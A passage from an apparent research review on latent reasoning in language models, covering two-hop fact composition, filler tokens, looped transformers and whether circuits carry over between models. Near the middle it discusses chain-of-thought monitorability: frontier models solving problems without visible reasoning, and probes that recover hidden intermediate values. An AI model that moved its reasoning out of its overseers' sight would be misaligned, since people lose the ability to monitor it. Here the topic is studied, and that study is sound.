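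The other models relied on shortcuts. In the training problems, fewer links tended to lead into the correct node than into the wrong one. When Cheng and Zhang reversed this difference without changing the correct answer, the models that answered directly or used pause tokens became much less accurate. The proof-writing model used a similar cue to choose its first step. These tests hardly affected the latent-reasoning models.

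However, the results on longer problems do not isolate the effect of length, because Cheng and Zhang generated those problems with a different procedure. It gave the two candidates matching paths, which probably removed some of the cues that the other models relied on. Losing those cues may explain part of these models' drop in accuracy.

Interventions on one of the latent-reasoning models give clearer evidence of a search. When it answers, this model has access only to its six internal vectors. Cheng and Zhang changed a link in the problem, then copied one vector from the altered run into the original run. Changes to links near the starting node affected the answer from early steps onwards, while changes to more distant links affected it only at later steps. Since six steps were enough for problems of up to twelve hops, the model must often handle more than one hop per step. Cheng and Zhang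 leave open whether larger pretrained models search in this way.

A model that feeds its vectors back does not necessarily work through a chain step by step. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested CODI, a latent-reasoning model, on chains of calculations. On two-hop problems, CODI stored the intermediate result in its internal vectors. On longer ones, probes and the logit lens revealed only the last intermediate result, not the earlier ones. A step-by-step solution may also fail on longer chains. The small looped model in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) was trained on up to five hops and had perfect accuracy at eight, but fell to chance at ten.

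### When the links are in the weights

In all these tasks, the prompt contains the links. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) examines small looped models that memorised the links in training. The prompt gives a starting entity and a list of relations, so the model has to retrieve every link from its weights. Probes detected the intermediate entities in the right order over successive loops, although training rewarded only the final answer.

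Massoli and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these entities. In a model that runs its block six times, they replaced the part of one token's activation that represents the current entity with the corresponding part from another chain. On ten-hop chains, the answer changed to match the new entity in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the loop. When the other chain had reached the same entity by a different route, the answer stayed the same more than 99% of the time. The model therefore seems to continue from the current entity, regardless of how it got there.

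The timing of retrieval is less stable and depends on how the model was trained. In a separate experiment with single facts about invented people, when training scored only the last loop, models that had memorised more facts needed more loops before a fact became readable. When Massoli and colleagues scored every loop and gave each its own output stage, the facts were almost fully readable after the first loop in all eight configurations. A delay of several loops therefore does not mean that a fact takes several steps to retrieve.

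## Answers without written reasoning: two-hop facts and filler tokens

The question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a chain too. One fact leads from the song to John Lennon, and another leads from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity and does not appear in the question. In a pointer-chasing program both links would be in the prompt, but here the model has to retrieve them from its weights.

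Studies of small models suggested that language models would do badly on two-hop questions unless they could write out the steps. They also suggested that models would need special training to benefit from filler tokens, which are meaningless symbols, such as a row of dots, placed between a question and its answer. Researchers have since tested both predictions on much larger models.

### Combining facts about invented entities

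*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) showed that small transformers trained from scratch on invented symbols could learn to answer two-hop questions in a single forward pass, but only after very long training. The skill was also brittle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the set-up in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* to find out where it fails.

Their eight-layer transformer saw every single fact in training. It also saw some two-hop questions, but these drew on only part of the facts, and the rest never appeared in a combination. This gives four kinds of new two-hop question:

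| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| combined in training | combined in training | perfect, after a long delay |
| never combined | combined in training | improves later still |
| combined in training | never combined | near chance |
| never combined | never combined | near chance |

The model could recite each fact in the last two rows separately, but it lacked training in using the second fact as a second step.

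### Why the second lookup fails

Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to locate the model's representation of the bridge entity at layer 5. They then replaced that activation with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the model still answered correctly, so it had learned to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it. Replacements from combined facts began to preserve the correct answer at about the time the model mastered the first kind of question in the table. Replacements from never-combined facts began to do so at about the time it improved on the second kind.

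The second step fails for a different reason. When the model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers only turn the result into an output. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the final layer's activation from layer 5's. This worked almost perfectly for single facts and clearly less well for two-hop questions. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, so the upper layers must do the second lookup. They have learned to do this only for facts that were second steps in training.

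Two remedies are consistent with this diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the missing single facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words, and accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially. They also trained a looped version of the model in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. Its second pass can reuse the layers that already store the fact, and it learned to answer all four kinds of question.

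Pretrained models fail in a similar way. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes a study in which copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers to two-hop questions. In those cases, the model had probably found the bridge entity only after the layers that could have used it.

### Russ, Hay and the city of Showing

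Real-world questions are a poor test of whether a language model combines facts. A web page may state that Yoko Ono married the singer of *Imagine*, in which case the model can recall the combined fact. The model might also associate the song with her name without retrieving Lennon.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out both routes by using fictional facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They wrote 693 such pairs. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, to teach the models the format. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings. The test was whether the models could immediately answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

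All four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, performed at chance when they couldn't write out the steps. They did well when they could, and they recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Balesni and colleagues could also measure the probability that the models gave to the right city, and found it was no higher than the probability they gave to a city that answered a different question.

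One possible cause is that the facts are stored in the wrong layers. A model has to look up Russ's wife before it looks up her birthplace, so the first fact must be available in an earlier layer. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time by chance, and accuracy should have been near 50% instead of zero. Balesni and colleagues still tested this explanation by training the marriages into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy did not improve.

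The small transformer suggests why the right order may not be enough. When Llama learns Hay's birthplace, it starts from the word "Hay" in the text, but in the two-hop question it has to start from an internal vector produced by another lookup. Balesni and colleagues suspect that this vector is suited to producing the word "Hay" and not to looking up something about her. The extra training that worked in the small transformer removed this mismatch by presenting the facts as internal vectors.

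Balesni and colleagues also rewarded Llama for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. The model learned to do so on the training questions but not on new ones, so this experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if the model reliably represented the bridge entity at that layer.

Llama could combine the same kind of facts if both had appeared in one training document, but in that case it may have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing. It also had some success when the prompt stated the facts. That version is easier, but the largest models in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, barely beat guessing on it.

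### One invented fact and one real one

The result changed when only the first fact was fictional. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked it who created her favourite language. The model already knew from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. No document could have linked the fictional Nadia to Odersky, so the model needs both facts to answer correctly.

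Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the new fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written steps. Because each question required both facts, the model could hardly have scored above 65%, so it combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it knew both.

Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model can combine two separately learned facts as long as one is natural. But they tested only the order with the fictional fact first, and order decides the outcome in the small transformer. A fictional first fact with a real second one resembles the second row of the table above, since text about Scala must often refer to the language indirectly. Two fictional facts resemble the last row. The small transformer therefore matches both of Llama's results. By the same comparison, a real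 fact followed by a fictional one should fail. One could test this by teaching a model the name of an invented dentist for John Lennon and then asking for the dentist of the performer of *Imagine*.

### How much exposure is necessary?

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, draw a stricter conclusion from small models. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend, an enemy, and attributes such as a birthday and a university. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch. The training text also contained two-hop statements for one group of people, while the other group appeared only in separate biographies.

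With the best mixture of formats, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in the first group who had not appeared in fine-tuning. For the second group, its accuracy never exceeded 2% with any format. Statements that omitted the bridge entity, such as "X's friend was born in May", were enough to produce the ability in the first group. Statements that also named the friend had no effect on their own. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2% for both groups.

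Karmim and colleagues infer that a model can combine facts about a person only if that person appeared in two-hop contexts during pretraining, and that a larger model would have the same limit. The model's success with those people may not involve combining facts, because its pretraining data included two-hop statements about them that it could have memorized.

Nadia is a counterexample to the strict version of the claim. She did not appear anywhere in Llama's pretraining data, yet Llama still answered some two-hop questions about her. This does not rule out a weaker version, in which what matters is exposure to the bridge entity. The biographies cannot distinguish the two versions because everyone in the second group had friends and enemies only within that group. Including an unexposed person with an exposed friend would have helped distinguish them.

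### Whether the hops run in order

The small transformer finds the bridge entity first and the answer afterwards. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretrained models follow this order on real-world questions with up to four hops. They selected questions that the model answered correctly and whose individual facts it could also recall. To see what an activation encodes, they used Patchscopes, which copies the activation into a placeholder in another prompt and lets the model continue the text. If the continuation names Lennon, the activation presumably encoded Lennon.

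The table shows the average earliest layer at which this method revealed the first bridge entity (at the last token of the question's subject) and the answer (at the last token of the question).

| Hops | Llama 3 8B: first bridge | Llama 3 8B: answer | GPT-J-6B: first bridge | GPT-J-6B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

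On four-hop questions, Llama's answer appears in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity it supposedly depends on. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. A strict chain of lookups, one after another through the layers, could not produce it. They propose instead that early layers recall many things related to the question, including likely answers, at several tokens at once, and that later attention layers select one.

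The averages for GPT-J support this less well. In these averages, the answer never comes before the first bridge entity, although on three-hop questions it comes slightly before the second. Only 42 four-hop questions met the conditions for GPT-J. Liu and colleagues report that counts over individual questions do show more inversion as the number of hops grows.

Early answers may also come from questions that are easy to guess. A long question that ends by asking for a country has few plausible answers, and a model could guess one from a few words. Memory also helps. When Llama 3 8B knew the single facts behind a question, it got 59% of two-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions right, while its instruction-tuned version was at chance on questions that combined two fictional facts. Part of that gap may exist because facts learned in pretraining are easier to combine, but part of it probably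 comes from recall of combined facts and lucky association. Liu and colleagues cite work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact.

Layer-order inversion thus shows that not every correct answer passes through its bridge entities in sequence. It does not show that a model can skip them when it can't answer from memory or by guessing, because nobody has looked for inversion on questions like those about Nadia. Balesni and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues found both genuine two-hop circuits and shortcut circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so both kinds of processing can exist in one model.

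### What dots can and cannot add

A chain of thought and a row of dots both give a model more tokens to process, but only the chain of thought passes results back to the first layer. The dots are the same for every question. They don't change the number of layers between question and answer, and they hardly affect the opaque serial depth discussed earlier. They let the model do more work in parallel, because it can compute something different at each dot. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) cites theoretical work in which such tokens extend what a transformer can express.

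Models do not always learn to use the extra computation that filler tokens allow. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found in 2024 that small transformers could learn to compute with filler tokens. But Brauer and colleagues explain that the training had to include written solutions to the same task, with steps that could be computed in parallel. Balesni and colleagues add that training worked only with a particular mixture of examples with and without written reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no benefit. Special pause tokens helped models that were trained with them throughout pretraining, but gave mixed results when they were introduced only in fine-tuning.

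### Gains without any training

Brauer and colleagues found that two large open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion), benefit from filler without being trained to use it. The prompt included five solved examples that also contained filler. The table shows accuracy without filler and with the best amount of it.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
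| One fact plus a number | the age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | |
| Two facts | the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | the last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Chained equations | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The chained equations are close to a recurrence task. The model has to get from 51 to 102, then to 81, 243 and finally 164. All these values depend on the prompt, so memorised answers cannot explain the gain.

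Dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well. Numbers or letters in scrambled order helped less. Filler before the question did not help, which makes sense if the model uses the filler to process the question, since attention cannot reach later words. Even a large model may benefit little. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, also improved when Brauer and colleagues suppressed its written reasoning. When it produced the filler itself, by writing 25 numbers in order before answering, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 46%.

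### Intermediate values at the dots

When filler dots are added, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 shifts some of its attention from the question to the dots. At layer 40, the question's share falls from 16% to 3–4%, while 100 dots receive 18%. The dots attend to the question and to each other.

On the task with two facts, the logit lens usually showed the first number (74 for tungsten) at the early dots and the second (6 for carbon) at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but their sum did not, so the model had failed at the addition rather than the recall.

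What the dots hold influences the model's answer but does not determine it alone. Brauer and colleagues tested this with pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. They replaced the keys and values that later tokens read from the dots with those from the other question in the pair. The other question's answer rose, on average, from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. On the equations, the corresponding answer rose from 236th to 15th place, and the model gave it 6% of the time. Another 28% of answers changed to something else.

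The effect also depends on which positions are replaced. For the first of two facts, replacing only the 12 positions where the logit lens had most often shown the number produced 93% of the effect of replacing all 53. Replacing the other 41 had little effect.

In the chained equations without filler, the values from 51 to 164 appear one after another at the answer position, from earlier layers to later ones. With dots, they appear in the same layer order but across many positions. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it. Filler therefore seems to let the model use more positions in a single pass, without adding further steps. It is unclear why this would double accuracy on a chain. Perhaps the model computes some values at several dots, so that one error does less damage.

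Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. They applied the logit lens at every dot in the upper half of the layers, removed tokens common across all questions, and gave the 50 strongest remaining tokens to another language model. That model's top two guesses included the right values in 82–94% of cases, depending on the task and model. These figures cover only questions that the first model had answered correctly. Without the second model, the right values were among the two strongest tokens in 35–85% of cases.

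The second model can supply facts that are not in the list. On the task with two facts, DeepSeek's list often contained the names of elements as well as numbers. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two correct numbers in the list with random ones, the second model still named both correct numbers 39% of the time, presumably because it had already learned facts such as the atomic number of tungsten. The equations are least affected by this problem because they contain only arbitrary names and numbers. On that task, the middle value was among the two strongest tokens 82% of the time, and the second model's guesses added nothing.

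### Gains that do not depend on the question

Some of the benefit of filler has nothing to do with solving the problem. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 frontier models on sums with five to seven nested operations and on multiplication of four-digit numbers. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. These are four of the models:

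| Model | Nested sums | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% → 57% | 72% → 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% → 62% | 96% → 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% → 33% | 71% → 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11% → 10% | 70% → 69% |

Filler doubled one model's accuracy on chained equations, but a successor of that model gained nothing from it on nested sums. The kind of filler also matters, though not consistently. On multiplication, the types that hurt Qwen3-235B most when the prompt had no solved examples helped it most when there were ten. In another Qwen model, lists of animals or colours cut multiplication accuracy from about 90% to almost zero because the model stopped giving short answers.

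Baherwani and colleagues then blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them. In one setting, multiplication without solved examples, Qwen3-235B still improved. Computation at the filler tokens couldn't have used the question, so the gain must come from something else, such as a change in how the model spreads its attention. In DeepSeek V3, by contrast, Brauer and colleagues found that the values at the dots were specific to the question. A rise in accuracy with filler is therefore not enough to establish hidden reasoning without further evidence like the replacement experiments.

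Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect in Qwen3-235B through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither produced a benefit from filler that lasted into testing. Small transformers also had difficulty learning to use filler when trained to do so. The larger models that do use it acquired the ability as a by-product of ordinary training, which the small-model experiments gave no reason to expect.

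### Failures that were not limits

Under its present title, the study of fictional couples warns against spurious failures caused by artificial set-ups as well as spurious successes from memory and shortcuts. Karmim and colleagues cite it under an earlier title, *The two-hop curse*, whose subtitle added that models taught two linked facts do not learn to connect them. Readers could easily read that subtitle as a law about language models.

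The small-model studies prove that transformers can learn to combine stored facts and to compute at filler tokens, since one working example of each is enough. Their failures are weaker evidence, because each shows only that certain data and a certain amount of training did not produce the ability. A depth theorem can establish that no model of a given depth can do a task, but two or three lookups are far too few for such a theorem to apply.

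Frontier models have since overcome several of these failures. Every model in Karmim and colleagues' study failed on three-hop questions. Brauer and colleagues report that in Ryan Greenblatt's tests without written steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 18% of three-hop questions about real facts, and 34% when given 300 filler tokens. Models are more likely to have memorized answers about real facts than about fictional ones, but it is not obvious why filler tokens would help a model recall them.

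On the nested sums, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 23% without filler or written steps, and the later GPT-5.5 scored 99.8%. Baherwani and colleagues caution that both scores may be affected by selection effects, because OpenAI's interface does not let researchers write the beginning of the model's answer.

The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Citing the institute, the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier solved problems that would take about six minutes.

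OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found two causes of this trend. Models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model predicts text more accurately, and some changes of architecture also help. The small-model studies of facts and filler varied the training data far more than they varied either of these. Architecture may be especially important for GPT-6 Astra, which *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) notes is reportedly a looped transformer. If it is, the small looped transformer that learned all four kinds of two-hop question would be a better comparison than one that runs each layer once.

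## Whether mechanisms recur across models, sizes and task variants

We need a way to tell when two models work alike before we can call one a good comparison for the other. Most of the studies so far explain one model in detail, while the studies in this section compare many models, usually on simpler tasks, to find what stays the same.

### What would make two circuits the same

Trott's five kinds of correspondence between circuits each lead to a different test.

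| Kind | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Functional | removing either circuit changes its model's behaviour in the same way |
| Developmental | the circuits form after a similar amount of training |
| Positional | they occupy the same layers, or the same relative depth |
| Relational | their parts connect to the same types of component |
| Configurational | they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations |

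Trott considers only the first criterion necessary. Meeting the others makes it more credible that two circuits are the same. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it, meet the first four criteria in many models. When writing *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott knew of no study that had tested them on the fifth.

Trott tried out the scheme on an even simpler component, the head that attends to the previous token. The sample was 36 Pythia models: nine random seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each head $h$ and each sentence of $n$ tokens, Trott computed

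$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1),$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to the token before it.

Models of all four sizes developed such heads after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Their training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply. The layer in which the heads formed was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and across sizes the heads tended only weakly towards the middle layers.

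The timing matches less closely than the correlations suggest. Each curve follows the model's strongest head, starting low and rising steeply once, so any two curves correlate highly if they rise at roughly the same time. Trott also measured only attention, so the study does not establish that these heads have the same function in every model.

### The same algorithm in different heads

An older study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), did look at function. It followed circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. One of its four tasks was indirect object identification, a standard test in this field. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". In Pythia-160M, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice,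 others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies "Mary".

The three-step algorithm persisted even as the individual heads carrying it out changed. In Pythia-160M, for example, one head began copying names after four billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, while other heads took over. At checkpoints throughout the rest of training, and in every model with at least 160 million parameters, the expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect at each step.

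This is good evidence that an algorithm can outlast the parts that carry it out. But Tigges and colleagues traced the algorithm over time for only this task, and all their models share a design and training data. They warn that harder tasks, which small models cannot do, may allow more varied algorithms.

### Low-dimensional cores

If the parts vary, one could look for what stays the same. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) searches for the few directions along which a model's activations vary a lot and which strongly affect the answer. These directions form a core if the model can still do the task with them alone and fails without them.

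Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers on a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each model had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations. The cores lay in almost perpendicular directions, so comparing them directly would have shown no similarity. But the rule that takes each core from one step to the next had nearly the same eigenvalues in all three models, and they matched those of the true chain. Eigenvalues describe how a system evolves regardless of the coordinates used. Three other networks, trained on addition modulo 53, all learned rotations, but at different frequencies.

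Schiffman then examined six pretrained models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. Each had a one-dimensional core for subject-verb agreement. Reversing it in one model after "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The positions of the same prompts along this dimension correlated across model families at 0.62 to 0.94. Some correlation is expected, since every model that picks the right verb has to separate singular from plural prompts, but the correlations remained positive after Schiffman removed the effect of the nouns' number.

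Indirect object identification needed two cores, one at the repeated name and one at the last token. When Schiffman altered the first core, a linear map fitted within the same model predicted, on average, 77% of the change in the second. A map fitted on another model still predicted 60% after Schiffman aligned the two models' activations. This is evidence that the models share a step as well as a variable. It doesn't show which heads and MLPs carry out the step, or whether they do so in the same way. Schiffman also had to choose the task and the output score in advance, which is harder for a long chain of updates whose intermediate states nobody knows how to specify.

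### Predicting a larger model's circuit

A more demanding use of a small model is to predict which parts of a larger one matter. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, learned a matrix that converts importance scores for a small model's heads and MLPs into scores for a larger model's. They judged the result by faithfulness, a common measure of how much of a model's behaviour a circuit $C$ preserves:

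$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is performance on the task, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part fed activations from an altered prompt. A circuit that matches the full model's performance scores 1, and one that exceeds it scores above 1.

The table gives their results for multiple-choice questions, averaged over circuits of different sizes. An untrained matrix scores about 0.25, so the last column is the ratio of the predicted and direct scores after subtracting that baseline from each.

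| Models | Predicted circuit | Circuit found directly | Reported recovery | Recovery above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

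The one complete success is partly due to a weak standard, because the circuit found directly in the 3-billion-parameter model was poor. Almost nothing carried over for Qwen. The test set had only 50 questions, but the decline is large. Shao and colleagues also tried matching layers by relative depth alone, which scored no better than the untrained matrix on any of six tasks. This agrees with Trott's finding that position is a poor guide. Even the learned matrix does not predict from the small model alone, since training it requires interventions on the large one.

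Differences in architecture may be as much of an obstacle as differences in size. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that models with about a billion parameters but different architectures had different circuits for the same tasks. According to the paper, researchers would have to analyse each frontier model separately if this also holds at 70 billion parameters and above.

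### Small changes to the task

A circuit found for a task may not cover every variant of that task, even in the same model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the number of items, the wording or the kind of name. They found a circuit for each variant, keeping 5% of the connections between components, and tested it on related variants. One task was the box task without changes to the boxes' contents. The table compares the circuit found with two objects to the one found with each number of objects.

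| Objects in the text | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-object circuit | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, circuit for that number | 1.11 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two-object circuit | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, circuit for that number | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

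In Qwen, the circuit found with two objects explains much less of the model's behaviour on five or more objects than a circuit found with that many. In Llama, the gap is mostly smaller. The two-object circuit is therefore incomplete but still useful. Qwen also answers correctly only 68% of the time with two objects, compared with 98% with five, so the simplest version of the task was not the best one for finding its mechanism.

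The position of the object mattered more. With eight objects, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.27 on questions about the last, while the circuit for last-object questions scored 0.93. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that models mostly find objects at either end of a list by position, so the two circuits may implement the same kind of mechanism through different connections.

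Across all tasks and three models, 43 of 136 pairs of variants had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure, so some failures were small. In one of the seven pairs, the shortfall in one direction was 0.92 against 0.98.

### One of many circuits

Structural overlap is a poor test of whether two circuits do the same thing. Rai and colleagues' circuits for adding two numbers and adding three shared only 36% of their combined connections, yet each did as well on the other's task as the circuit found for that task. Some pairs of box circuits shared more than 45%, but neither circuit worked on the other's task. Even two circuits found from separate halves of the same data shared only 58%.

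Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All the circuits were for copying a token from earlier in the text, with tokens ranging from rare to common. The circuits differed with token frequency, but the models did not seem to have specialised. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in the four larger models a core shared by most frequency bands gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

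Repeated searches on tokens of the same frequency also returned different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that a search returns one of many equivalent circuits. When a model has several ways to compute an answer, small differences in the data determine which one the algorithm prunes. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used separate components, and the tests distinguished the two.

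The choice of search method has a similar effect. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), one method found a circuit for indirect object identification that was as faithful as those found by other methods but contained none of the heads known from earlier work. A faithful circuit can also make two tasks appear to share a mechanism when they may not. Rai and colleagues found a single circuit using a mixture of sums and box questions. It scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes, although circuits found on either task alone scored at most 0.12 on the other.

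If a toy model and a large one use different sets of heads, that is weak evidence that their algorithms differ. A high faithfulness score is also weak evidence of a single algorithm. Testing each circuit on the other's inputs is more informative but possible only within one model, so across models researchers have to compare the effects of matched interventions.

### Agreeing on the answer and on the reasons

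Some interventions need no access to a model's internals. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when an open model can stand in for a closed one, comparing eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. On one benchmark, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, they measured how well one model's preference for yes over no predicted another's, for each pair of models. They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how well the changes in the two models' preferences matched.

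Median agreement between models ($r^2$, where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of deletions. Agreement on the effects fell to 0.17 when single words were deleted instead. So models that agree on an answer often rely on different parts of the text.

The gap between 0.72 and 0.45 is partly an artefact, however, because two competent models both lean towards yes when yes is correct, which raises their agreement on answers. The figures were 0.50 and 0.43 among questions whose correct answer was yes, and 0.41 and 0.43 among those whose correct answer was no. When both models were right, they agreed more on the effects of deletions than on the strength of their preference. Their agreement about which sentences matter is still moderate, well below the 0.91 or more that repeated measurements of the same model would allow.

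Attention patterns made the models look more similar than they were. The median agreement between open models' attention patterns was 0.90, but one model's attention predicted almost none of the effect of deletions in another. This is a reason for caution about the previous-token heads in Trott's study, which identified them by attention alone.

For some questions, an open model can still help identify what influenced a closed one. When one passage sentence strongly supported Qwen2.5-14B's own answer, Qwen correctly identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% otherwise. A simple count of shared words was right 63% of the time when Qwen's answer had that strong support.

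### How far the comparisons reach

| Study | Largest model | Widest change of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trott | 410 million parameters | none |
| Tigges and colleagues | 2.8 billion | four simple tasks, each with its own circuits |
| Schiffman | 32 billion | two grammatical tasks, with new names and sentences |
| Shao and colleagues | 8 billion | matrix trained on five tasks and tested on a sixth |
| Rai and colleagues | 8 billion | two to eight objects, or names replaced by letters |
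| Makou and colleagues | 1.4 billion | rare or common tokens, with a smaller test on verb agreement |
| Chlenski and colleagues | 14 billion for internals; GPT-4.1 and other commercial models from outside | four benchmarks, each analysed separately |

The DeepSeek and Kimi models that benefit from filler tokens have at least 20 times as many parameters as the largest model whose internals appear in this table. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces do not provide token probabilities. The tasks are also very different from long recurrences. The contents of the boxes in Rai and colleagues' task never change, and none of these studies follows a mechanism from short to long chains of updates while also varying model size.

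## Which claims a toy study can support about a large model

Nobody has followed one mechanism from a toy model to a frontier model, so applying findings from one to the other rests partly on inference. Biologists face the same problem when they test chemicals on animals. Aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce, cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People with more exposure to aflatoxins also get liver cancer more often, but many of them have hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Giving people aflatoxins to test their effect would be unethical, so researchers had to find another way to learn whether humans respond like rats or like mice.

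### The extrapolator's circle

The simplest policy is to assume that a finding carries over from one system to another unless there is a known reason why it shouldn't. Trott points out that this gives the most freedom to researchers who know the least about the two systems, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the philosopher Daniel Steel's book about extending findings from one population to another, *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

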